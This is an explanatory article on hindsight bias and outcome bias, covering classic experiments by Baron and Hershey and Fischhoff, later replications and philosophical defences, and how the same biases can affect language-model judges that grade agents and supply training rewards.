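# Hindsight bias in human and language-model judges who grade decisions after the outcome is known

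## What it means to grade a decision after the fact

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision better or worse because of its result, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Both can arise whenever someone grades a decision after learning its outcome, such as when doctors review a colleague's case after the patient has died, a jury decides whether a company took enough care before an accident, or one language model grades another's work. Here, a *judge* is any person or language model that grades another's decision, and a *court judge* is the official who presides over a trial.

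### A good bet that lost

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, presented 40 people with a case about a young man with a steady job who receives a letter inviting him to look at some holiday property. As a prize for coming, he can choose either a certain $200 or a gamble with an 80% chance of $300 and otherwise nothing. He must mail in his choice beforehand. A fair roulette wheel settles the gamble, and the reader knows everything relevant about it that he does. He takes the gamble and wins nothing.

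Judges rated the thinking behind a man's choice on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was −6.5 when he did not win and 7.5 when he made the same choice and won.

The gamble pays 240 dollars on average. If the man values money roughly in proportion to its amount, which is plausible for sums this small, he picked the better option whether he wins or loses. Someone who thinks the sure 200 dollars was wiser may mark him down, but should mark him down just as much when he wins.

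Some notation makes this exact. Let *h* be the information set: everything the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, when deciding. Let *a* be the action, *o* the outcome, and *U(o)* the worth of that outcome to the decision-maker. The value of the action *ex ante*, meaning from the information available before the outcome, is

$$E[U(o)\mid h,a]=\sum_o P(o\mid h,a)\,U(o).$$

The realized value is *U(o)*, which a judge can see only *ex post*. If one dollar counts as one unit, the gamble has an ex-ante value of 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 0 = 240 and a realized value of either 300 or 0. The realized value minus the ex-ante value is luck, which is +60 with probability 0.8 and −240 with probability 0.2, and averages to zero.

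Decision quality depends on how the chosen action's expected value when the choice was made compares with that of the alternatives, here 240 against 200. Outcome quality is only the value actually obtained. A man who took the same gamble with a 30% chance of winning, and won, would have made a bad decision (90 against 200) with a good outcome.

In this definition, *h* includes what the decision-maker "could reasonably have found out." If the odds had been printed on the back of the letter and the man had never turned it over, they would still belong to *h*, and a judge could fairly fault him for ignoring them. Baron and Hershey call information Actor Information if only the decision-maker has it, Judge Information if only the judge has it, and Joint Information if both do. In the roulette case, everything except the result is Joint Information. A result can be fair evidence about things the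 decision-maker knew and the judge does not, which is the main innocent explanation for a gap in ratings. That explanation fails here because the decision-maker knew nothing that the judge does not.

### Two errors, two measurements

In Baron and Hershey's account, knowing the outcome can affect a judge's grade in two ways. A judge who learns that a man took a risk and lost may come to think that losing was likely, and mark him down for taking a bad risk. That error about probability is hindsight bias. A judge who has the odds exactly right may still mark him down because he lost. This direct effect of the outcome on the grade is outcome bias, as Baron and Hershey set out to isolate it.

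Hindsight bias and outcome bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a man turns down a sure 100 dollars to spin a wheel that might pay 300, and judges must estimate his odds from a description of the wheel. Judges who have not heard the result put his chance of winning at 80% and call the gamble the better option. Two other judges, Ruth and Tom, learn that he lost. Ruth also says 80% but calls the gamble a poor decision, so she shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Tom shows hindsight bias without outcome bias, because he says the chance was only 50% but still calls the gamble the better option, since half of 300 is 150, which is more than 100.

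Tom's error is harmless only because the margin was wide. If the sure prize were set back to 200 dollars, he would condemn a sound choice because he would be applying correct arithmetic to a wrong probability. Any judge whose estimate of the chance of winning fell below two-thirds would then reverse the verdict.

Neither error is visible in a single grade. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of experiments from 1975, points out that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to an event that happens once, so there is usually no true figure to hold against the judge's. The way round this is to compare groups. Fischhoff assigned readers at random to a Before group, which read an account of an event without its ending, or to an After group, which read the same account plus a sentence stating how it ended. The measure of hindsight bias is the difference in the probabilities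 they gave:

$$H(o)=\bar P(o\mid \text{judges who know } o)-\bar P(o\mid \text{judges who know no outcome}).$$

In Fischhoff's first experiment it averaged 10.8 percentage points.

For outcome bias the measure is a difference in ratings, with the information and the action held fixed:

$$B=\bar R(h,a,\text{good outcome})-\bar R(h,a,\text{bad outcome}).$$

For the roulette case, *B* is 7.5 − (−6.5) = 14 points on a 60-point scale. Baron and Hershey found an average of 9.9 points over four such pairs of gambles. The judge needs to know the odds as well as the story. Otherwise the outcome may change the rating by changing the judge's estimate of the odds, and *B* will mix errors in estimating the odds with errors in rating the decision. It also helps to have a group that isn't told the result. Baron and Hershey had no such group for their gambles, so we can't tell how much of the 14 points was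 credit for winning and how much was blame for losing.

### Why results make a poor answer key

Scoring each decision by how it turned out removes the need for judges, but it can mark a good decision as a bad one. In the case of the man and his prize, it would rate the gamble, which is the better option, as the worse one in one spin out of five. Averaging over many spins makes this error less likely. The winnings from a single spin have a standard deviation of 120 dollars, so the uncertainty in the average over 36 independent spins is 20 dollars. That is half the gamble's 40-dollar advantage, so the gamble will usually have the higher average. However, few decisions that anyone wants to grade recur 36 times at the same odds.

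A single outcome is also a poor test of a forecast, although the Brier score is a fair test of a long record. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, coded 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of winning but loses. A forecaster who correctly said 80% scores 0.64, while one who said 50% scores 0.25. Over many such bets, the first forecaster does better, averaging about 0.16 against 0.25.

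Helzner (2026) objects to grading decisions by their outcomes, only partly because of luck. The paper, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, is a methodological study of how to assess a decision-maker from a body of choices. One method is to score the choices against a key of correct answers, but many tasks have no such key. For the insurance claims in Helzner's study, building one would have meant asking experts what they would choose, at some cost, and the key would have depended on which experts were asked. A key of realized outcomes is easier to get, but Helzner writes that it "measures the wrong thing". Such a key is subject to chance, and it also leaves out what the decision-maker believed and wanted in the circumstances. Helzner allows it only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn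 the real probabilities.

The alternative is to test choices against the decision-maker's own beliefs and aims. The standard is subjective expected utility: attach a subjective probability to each consequence of an option, weight the worth of each consequence by it, add up, and prefer the option with the highest total. Nobody follows this perfectly, so Helzner measures the degree of conformity with a single number, α. If option *r* has expected utility η_r, on a scale where the worst consequence counts 0 and the best counts 1, the chance of choosing it is

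$$P(\text{choose } r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}}.$$

The choice is random when α = 0, and the best option becomes more likely to be chosen as α grows, approaching certainty. On this scale, the man's gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure prize about 0.67. Someone with α = 10 would take the gamble about 79% of the time, and someone with α = 20 about 94%. The formula does not include the wheel's result.

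Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them triage insurance claims and bet on urns at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose. On the urn bets, its median α dropped from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend, but the insurance test was too coarse to detect even an effect as large as GPT-4o's, and Helzner rejects using the numbers to rank rationality. The exercise shows that one can grade consistency without an answer key, but it is much weaker evidence about the models themselves.

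A decision can also be coherent without being good. A man who bets at terrible odds because he dreamed that he could not lose is coherent, but his beliefs are at fault, and only a comparison with *h* would show this. Choices alone also reveal little about beliefs and aims separately. In Helzner's simulations, the two traded off against each other. Similarly, a man who turns down the gamble may distrust the wheel or may have little use for the extra hundred dollars.

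It is therefore better to ask for the decision-maker's belief directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) elicits a model's probability for an event and its decision under stated stakes. It expresses the stakes in equivalent ways, so an instruction to act above a 33% probability should produce the same choices as an instruction that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) adds that evidence may settle the probability but leave the action undecidable if nobody has said how to value the consequences. Likewise, a judge who does not know the decision-maker's aims may know the probability and still be unable to grade the decision.

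### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that reads another model's work and grades it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges for agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. The judge reads the record of what the agent did and predicts whether it succeeded. Developers resort to such a judge when a direct check is impossible or destructive. For example, to verify that an agent can issue a refund on a live system, somebody would have to let a real refund go through.

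For open-ended work, the judge often follows a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out a scheme in which the judge marks each criterion true or false. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for advice about the prize might give 3 points for comparing the average payoffs, 2 for stating the odds correctly and −2 for inventing a fact. Advice that does all three scores (3 + 2 − 2)/5, or 0.6.

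That score can serve as a *reward*, the number that a model, called the *policy*, is trained to increase. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Four answers with scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 average 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. This step doesn't depend on why the judge gave a score, so a lower score for bad luck affects the policy just as a lower score for bad reasoning does. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same.

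When a task has no checkable answer, people naturally want a judge that knows more than the policy. A judge with the same information can only reread it, and Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, warn that rewards from such a judge can pass on its own biases and limits. One can use a stronger model as the judge or show the judge something extra, such as a reference solution. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) therefore sorts evaluators both by what does the evaluating and by what they may see. The hope is that the extra knowledge will reach the policy through the grades, but how much of it does has to be measured. When Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, the grader's knowledge accounted for about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

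When a judge grades an agent's action after the fact, the extra information is often the rest of the run. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had judges score 2,849 actions from 167 agent runs, first with only the history up to each action and then with increasing amounts of what followed. One judge's rankings moved further from the originals as it saw more of the run. In an example about heating a mug, that judge gave more credit to early steps once it could see what they had made possible. The judges were asked how far an action had contributed to progress, so the later steps were proper evidence. If they had been asked whether the action was sensible given what the agent knew, the same steps would have been outcome knowledge. *Counsel* (2026) is stricter and gives its judge only what the agent had at the step being graded, plus the agent's output.

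Turtel and colleagues, who work at a company that builds forecasting models, use later knowledge to establish the outcome but don't let the model that has it grade the forecast. Their policy reads news up to a given date and states a probability for a later event. A second model, the *resolver*, reads what came out afterwards and reports only whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecast, so it can't rate it lower for having turned out wrong. A fixed formula then turns the probability and the result into a reward. Like the Brier score, the formula still gives a low reward to an unlucky forecast, but over many events honest probabilities receive the highest reward. This method requires a policy that states a probability and an event that clearly happens or doesn't. A treatment plan or a negotiating move offers neither, so somebody still has to read the decision and rate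 it.

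## The Gurkha war experiments: how knowing the result changes its apparent likelihood

Anyone who rates a decision has to judge what was likely when it was made. Three experiments Fischhoff published in 1975 measured how much knowing the result changes that judgment, and whether people can undo the change when asked to.

### One war with four endings

Fischhoff's best-known test passage, about 150 words from a history book, describes the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. Some of its facts favour the British. Hastings, the governor-general, had resolved to end the Gurkhas' raids, and the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men. Other facts favour the Gurkhas, who fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to the plains and had trouble finding the enemy. The British officers learned caution only after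 some sharp defeats. The passage leaves out how the war ended.

Students in Israel read an account of the war and assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to four possible endings. The Before group was not told how the war ended, and each of the four After groups was told that a different ending had happened. The British won, so three of the After groups were told a false ending. Fischhoff had chosen a war obscure enough that the students were unlikely to know who won.

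These are the average probabilities, in percent, from 100 English-speaking students, 20 to a group:

| Ending stated to the group | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Before) | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
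| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

In every column, the highest figure comes from the group told that this outcome had occurred. Readers told that the British had won thought a British victory was four times as likely as a Gurkha victory. Those told that the Gurkhas had won read the same facts but thought a Gurkha victory was more likely than a British one.

Fischhoff ran the test six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. This gave 24 comparisons between the After and Before groups' estimates of a stated outcome. The After group's estimate was higher in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points, and 22 of the differences were individually statistically significant. On average, being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds that readers gave it, and the effect was proportionally larger for outcomes that the Before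 group had thought unlikely. Only 2.1% of readers in the After groups gave the stated outcome a probability of 100%.

Knowing the result also changed which facts readers thought mattered. Readers rated the importance of each fact on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking sample, the fact that British officers were slow to learn caution got an average rating of 4.28 from readers who weren't told the result, 5.78 from those told the British won, and 4.11 from those told the Gurkhas won. Someone reviewing a decision could make the same mistake by treating a detail as an obvious warning sign only because of what happened later.

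### Answering as if one did not know

In the second experiment, 80 students read the same four events, each with an ending, and had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Researchers now give language models much the same instruction. It had little effect on the students. They still gave the stated outcome a higher probability than the Before group did in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. This was slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant.

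The Gurkha war itself was an exception. Readers trying to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% in the Before group, and the average increase across the four endings was only about one percentage point. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, and the overall result came mostly from the other three events.

The experiment also had no Before group of its own and used the figures from the first experiment, so differences between classes of students could have affected the comparison. Those differences can't explain the whole gap, because the After groups also differed from one another. Among readers trying to answer as if they didn't know the ending, those given the fourth ending of one therapy case put its likelihood at 52.8%, while those given one of the other three put it at between 26.4% and 37.4%.

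The third experiment comes closest to what a reviewer does. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the ending, had answered. This time a proper comparison group made the same guess without being told any ending. Students who knew the ending credited the others with foresight they had not had. Knowing it raised the guessed probability in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 percentage points on average. For a Gurkha victory, the guess rose from 24.5% to 42.6%.

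### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes three forms of the bias. One is *memory distortion*, which is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Fischhoff and Beyth found it in a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

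*Inevitability* is the belief that an event had to happen, and *foreseeability* is the belief that one knew, or would have known, that it was coming. The first Gurkha experiment mostly concerns inevitability, because its questions were about the war and not about the reader's ability to predict it. A person can hold one belief without the other. An engineer who finds a hidden crack in a crashed aircraft may conclude that the crash was bound to happen and also that no pilot could have foreseen it. A reviewer who assumes the crash was foreseeable because it was inevitable will blame the pilot unfairly.

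Roese and Vohs arrange the three components of hindsight bias as levels, with memory distortion at the bottom and foreseeability at the top. They cite 2010 experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff that changed the components separately, but they call the evidence for this scheme sparse.

### How the result gets into the estimate

Forgetting is the simplest explanation of hindsight bias, but it can't explain the Gurkha results, because those readers had made no earlier estimate. It could explain some of the Nixon results, since a person who can't recall an earlier estimate may guess at it from what she knows now.

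A second explanation, *knowledge updating*, doesn't depend on the reader forgetting an earlier estimate. Learning that the British won strengthens the reader's memory of facts that fit the result, such as the officers' new caution, but not of facts that point the other way. When someone then asks how likely a British victory was, the reader recalls the supporting facts first. Roese and Vohs cite two experiments that showed this process. In Louie's, people's spontaneous thoughts about a company tended to match the direction its share price had moved. In Carli's, people read about a romantic encounter, which for some of them ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it.

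Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of ordinary learning. Groß and colleagues found in 2023 that people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned the true values only for other objects of the same kind (described in Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, 2025). The shift went together with better estimates for new objects.

People may also reconstruct the past by working backwards from the outcome. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turnings that someone coming from the entrance could have taken. He also considered anchoring, in which people start from 100% for the event that happened and adjust downwards too little. He preferred the idea that people immediately absorb the outcome into everything else they know, because this takes no effort and so explains why they don't notice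 that their view has changed.

*Sense-making* goes beyond absorbing a fact to building a causal story in which the outcome follows from earlier events. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the stronger the bias. A surprising outcome can also strengthen it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The clearest evidence comes from thoughts about what might have been. Thinking only that a losing tennis player could have won tends to reduce the bias, but thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder can increase it, because it supplies a neat cause for the defeat. Both thoughts bring another result to mind, so attention to alternatives can't be the only thing that affects the bias.

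The evidence on whether motives contribute to hindsight bias is mixed. People like the world to be predictable, and those with a stronger need for order show more of the bias. People also like to think well of themselves, which can increase or reduce the bias. Several studies found less of it after a bad result, perhaps because people wanted to believe that nobody could have seen the result coming. Yet supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more of it after his election defeat in 1999 than his opponents did. One explanation is that people deny foresight when they were in control and might be blamed, but claim it when they were only watching, as judges of someone else's decision usually are. Pride can hardly explain the Gurkha results, since Israeli students in the 1970s had nothing at stake in a Himalayan war of 1814.

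### How large the effect is

Researchers compare such experiments by a standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. An earlier meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. With groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, which is close to the 2004 average.

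Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger average effect, 0.60. In a Brazilian replication of the same experiment with 431 people, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome. The pooled *d* across all their comparisons was 0.12.

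The meta-analyses make it unlikely that the bias is an accident of one laboratory, but its size clearly varies. Fischhoff would have found almost no bias in his second experiment if he had used only the Gurkha war. The effect is also an average over many people, so it doesn't show that any particular reviewer has misjudged any particular case.

### Remedies that work on the judge's own thinking

Telling people to ignore the outcome cut the average effect in Fischhoff's experiments by about 19% at best, from 10.8 points to 8.7. Fischhoff in 1977 and Wood in 1978 also explained hindsight bias to their participants and urged them to resist it, without success.

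People may not be trying very hard to ignore the answer, however. In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) gave people a task modelled on one of Fischhoff's, in which they learned the right answer to a multiple-choice question and estimated how many others would choose it. About 70% thought that using the answer would make their estimates more accurate. In a further study, the researchers asked people whether they would use the answer if they had it, then decided at random who would see it. Only those who said they wanted to use it showed hindsight bias. This is good evidence that willingness matters, but willingness was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

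If people use the information on purpose, a good reason might persuade them to stop. Dietvorst and Simonsohn tested this on mock jurors in a murder case that was weak except for the accused man's confession, made in a phone call that police had intercepted without a warrant. Fewer jurors voted guilty when the trial judge explained the consequences of allowing such searches. A juror can imagine the case without the confession because it is a single piece of evidence, but an outcome may be harder to disregard if it has already changed which facts seem important.

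The best-supported remedy is *consider-the-opposite*, in which the judge explains how an outcome that did not happen could have come about. This reminds the judge of facts that the known outcome had overshadowed and makes a single causal explanation less dominant. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 test by Arkes and colleagues in which clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Clinicians who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that the same kind of remedy also reduced the bias in readers who knew the results of scientific experiments.

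Asking people for too many alternatives can undo the benefit of considering them. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), among others, compared people who listed two explanations with people who listed ten. Those explaining how things could have turned out differently showed less bias when asked for two ways than when asked for ten. Thinking of ten is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. The pattern reverses when people list reasons for what did happen, because struggling to find ten makes the outcome look less predictable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend asking for two or three alternatives at most. Nearly all the experiments they cite for this come from Sanna, Schwarz and their co-authors, so the exact number is less well supported than the general method.

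Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who included more studies and defined experts more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

All these remedies assume that learning the outcome should not change the judge's estimate. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that it often should. He grants that an outcome doesn't change how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. But a judge may be unsure what that evidence was or how strongly it supported the outcome, and the outcome is evidence about both.

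A juror may have to decide how likely a train was to derail on a dangerous stretch of track. The railway's long-serving staff knew things about the line that are not in any court file. Because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, learning that a train did derail makes it more likely that what the staff knew pointed to danger. This is the case in which the result gives a judge evidence about information they could not see.

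Hedden's second argument applies even to a judge who has all the evidence. Suppose you have statistics on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the calculation. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. You think each is equally likely to be right, so your estimate is 50%. If you then hear that an exposed person got the cancer, you should think that the first calculation is very probably right, and so that the data supported a high chance of cancer all along.

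How far should the estimate rise? Let *X* be the degree to which the earlier evidence supported outcome *o*, which the judge doesn't know exactly. Suppose the judge trusts the evidence, in the sense that if *X* is 0.3, the outcome has a 30% chance of happening. By Bayes' rule,

$$E[X\mid o]=\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]}=E[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{E[X]}.$$

The justified rise is the variance of *X* divided by its average. In the cancer example, the estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.998. For a roulette wheel known to be fair, the variance is zero, so the estimate should not change.

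The Gurkha passage lies in between. Hedden's first argument has little force here, because Fischhoff asked how likely each ending was in the light of the passage, and readers had all of the passage. The second argument does apply, since nobody can say exactly what twelve facts about a campaign imply. By the formula, the rise for a British victory from 33.8% to 57.2% would be justified only for a very unsure reader, for whom *X* had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. That reader would have to find both 6% and 62% quite possible as the likelihood of a British victory given the passage. The average rise in the first experiment, 10.8 points from a base of 25, would need a standard deviation of about 16 points, which isn't absurd for such a vague question.

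Fischhoff used invented endings and assigned them at random, so the ending in a reader's booklet carried no information about what the passage supported. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he later described his contribution as devising tasks that distinguish the bias from the genuine learning an outcome can bring. The random assignment shows that the stated ending caused the shift, and that the shift did not bring readers closer to the answers of people who weren't given that ending. But the readers didn't know the endings were arbitrary. They believed they were reading history, and someone who believes a report can reasonably draw conclusions from it. Hedden's claim is about what it is reasonable to think given what one believes, so results from deceived readers can't refute it. Outside the laboratory, where outcomes do depend on the situations that produced them, letting the outcome change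 one's judgment would sometimes improve it.

The instruction to answer as if one did not know the outcome doesn't clearly refute the argument either. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post, applies the argument to a person's own earlier opinion. If people aren't sure how likely they thought an event was, and they trust their own judgment, learning that it happened is a reason to think they gave it a higher probability. One commenter objected that later news can't change the earlier probability. That is true, but people can be unsure what that probability was, and the news can help them estimate it. The argument is much weaker if they wrote the estimate down, because they can look it up.

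The experiments on listing alternatives are harder for Hedden to explain. Asking people for ten explanations instead of two changes the size of the bias, even though the number requested has no bearing on what the earlier evidence supported. Sanna and Schwarz also found that this effect disappeared when people could blame their difficulty in listing explanations on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. A judge who was only drawing reasonable conclusions from the outcome should not be so easily influenced by these details. But Hedden calls his defence partial and accepts that people may revise their judgments too far or for motives unrelated to evidence.

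He also warns that hiding outcomes from jurors, or having them consider the opposite, may make their judgments less accurate. Under the formula, this risk is greatest when the file gives the judge little information and the decision-maker knew much more. It shrinks as the file becomes more complete and the odds become clearer.

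## The surgery experiment: the same decision rated by its result

Hedden's defence of hindsight is weakest when the judge has all the relevant information and knows the odds. Baron and Hershey put judges in that situation in their 1988 experiments.

### The man with the heart condition

Baron and Hershey's main case describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed and interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to age 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

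Raters graded the decision from 3 to −3. A 3 meant it was clearly correct and the opposite choice would be inexcusable, a 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would also be reasonable, a 0 meant the two were equally good, and a −3 meant it was incorrect and inexcusable. Raters were told to grade the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

The operation seems like a reasonable choice. If surviving it means living to 70, the man can expect an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years in pain without it. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after a pilot study to make the decision seem difficult, and someone who dreads an early death could reasonably refuse. A rater might therefore give the decision a 2 or a 0, but should give the same rating whether the man survived or died.

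Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases. These are the average ratings for the operations, including versions in which the patient made the choice himself and versions about a liver complaint:

| Decision | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Heart operation, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver operation, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
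| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The gap averaged 0.70 across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their result. It was still 0.48 for decisions made by patients, who lack a physician's expertise, so the students probably didn't produce the whole gap by crediting the physician with knowledge that was not in the description.

Every student saw both endings of each case, spaced well apart. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and in 46% of the pairs the two ratings were equal. The successful ending got the higher rating in 44% of the pairs, and the failed ending in 9%.

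A second experiment, with 41 new raters and a scale from −30 to 30, tested whether the outcome biases ratings by changing how important each argument seems. A death on the operating table, for example, may draw attention to the risk and make the arguments against operating seem stronger. Raters therefore also scored the importance of each argument for and against. They gave the favourable arguments more weight after a success when a physician had chosen the operation, but the weights didn't shift reliably when the patient had chosen it. Decision ratings in the patient's case still differed by about 4 points between success and failure, so attention to particular arguments can explain only part of the bias.

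The same experiment included a case that raters got wrong whatever the result. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise the chance of cancer only to

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.2}\approx 17\%,$$

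which is below the agreed threshold. The X-ray can't change the treatment, and it has costs and dangers of its own, so the physician should skip it. Physicians who skipped it got an average of −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. Those who ordered it got 16.8 and 11.2. The result moved the ratings by 6 to 8 points, but the raters' preference for a useless test moved them by more than twice as much. Hiding the outcome from these raters would have left their larger mistake in place.

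Even the result of a rejected option can affect the grade. In the roulette case, raters also judged a man who chose the sure 200 dollars and then heard what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Hospital files seldom contain such information, since nobody knows how a patient would have fared without the operation, but anyone can look up the price of a share an investor decided not to buy.

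### Raters who thought the outcome should not count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still rated decisions significantly higher when the surgery succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but the gaps between their ratings of successes and failures ranged from 0.29 to 1.43, averaging about 0.7, the same as for the whole group. Four people is a tiny sample, but their ratings don't support the idea that judges can tell by introspection whether the outcome has affected their grades.

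A fourth experiment ruled out some remaining alternative explanations. Raters learned that the physician only advised on the operation, that the hospital's staff carried it out, and that nothing more could be learned about the odds. They also predicted the physician's future competence from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the figure to choose a doctor. For each kind of rating, Baron and Hershey excluded anyone who thought the outcome should count towards it. Good results still raised the decision ratings by 2.9 points out of 60 and the competence ratings by 3.4 points out of 100. Both effects were small, well below the 9.9 points for the gambles. Some people who defended using the outcome treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good result shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

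In these experiments each rater saw both endings, which might have led them to think the ending mattered. The fifth experiment avoided this by showing each of 111 students only one. It also set the merits of the decision against its result. In the scenario, a fellow student draws cards for both of you, and each red card pays each of you 20 dollars. One deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other has an unknown mix. She draws from the unknown deck first, puts the card back, and then switches to the known deck.

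If her first card was red, switching is a mistake, because the card suggests that the mystery deck is rich in red. If she began by thinking every proportion of red equally likely, she should now put the chance of another red card at two-thirds, against one-half for the ordinary deck. If the first card was black, the chance of red falls to one-third and she is right to switch. A student who switches after losing the first draw therefore makes a better choice than one who switches after winning it.

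Raters still favoured the winner. Of the 29 who read that she won both times, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that she lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Two larger studies

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people and published their main hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each person read one version and, before rating the decision, had to answer correctly who had made it, how many people die from the operation and how the operation had ended. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90.

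The standardized gaps are 1.10 and 0.77, two to three times the average found for hindsight bias, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Ratings of the physician also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84), so some people still approved of the decision after a failure while others condemned it.

Both gaps are wider than in 1988, when they were 0.90 for the physician's heart operation and 0.25 for the patient's. The 1988 raters saw both endings and could notice that nothing else had changed, while the online raters saw only one. This probably explains some of the increase, but 20 students in Pennsylvania and several hundred paid online workers may differ in other ways. Real reviewers, like the online raters, see only one ending.

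Most of the online raters also believed that the outcome should count, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, who broke their own rule by using it. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether it should count, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that it should not, and even their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The order of the questions may have contributed to these answers, because people who have just graded a decision harshly after a failure may then defend doing so. But a warning about bias will do little for a judge who, like most of Dietvorst and Simonsohn's participants, sees good reason to use the result.

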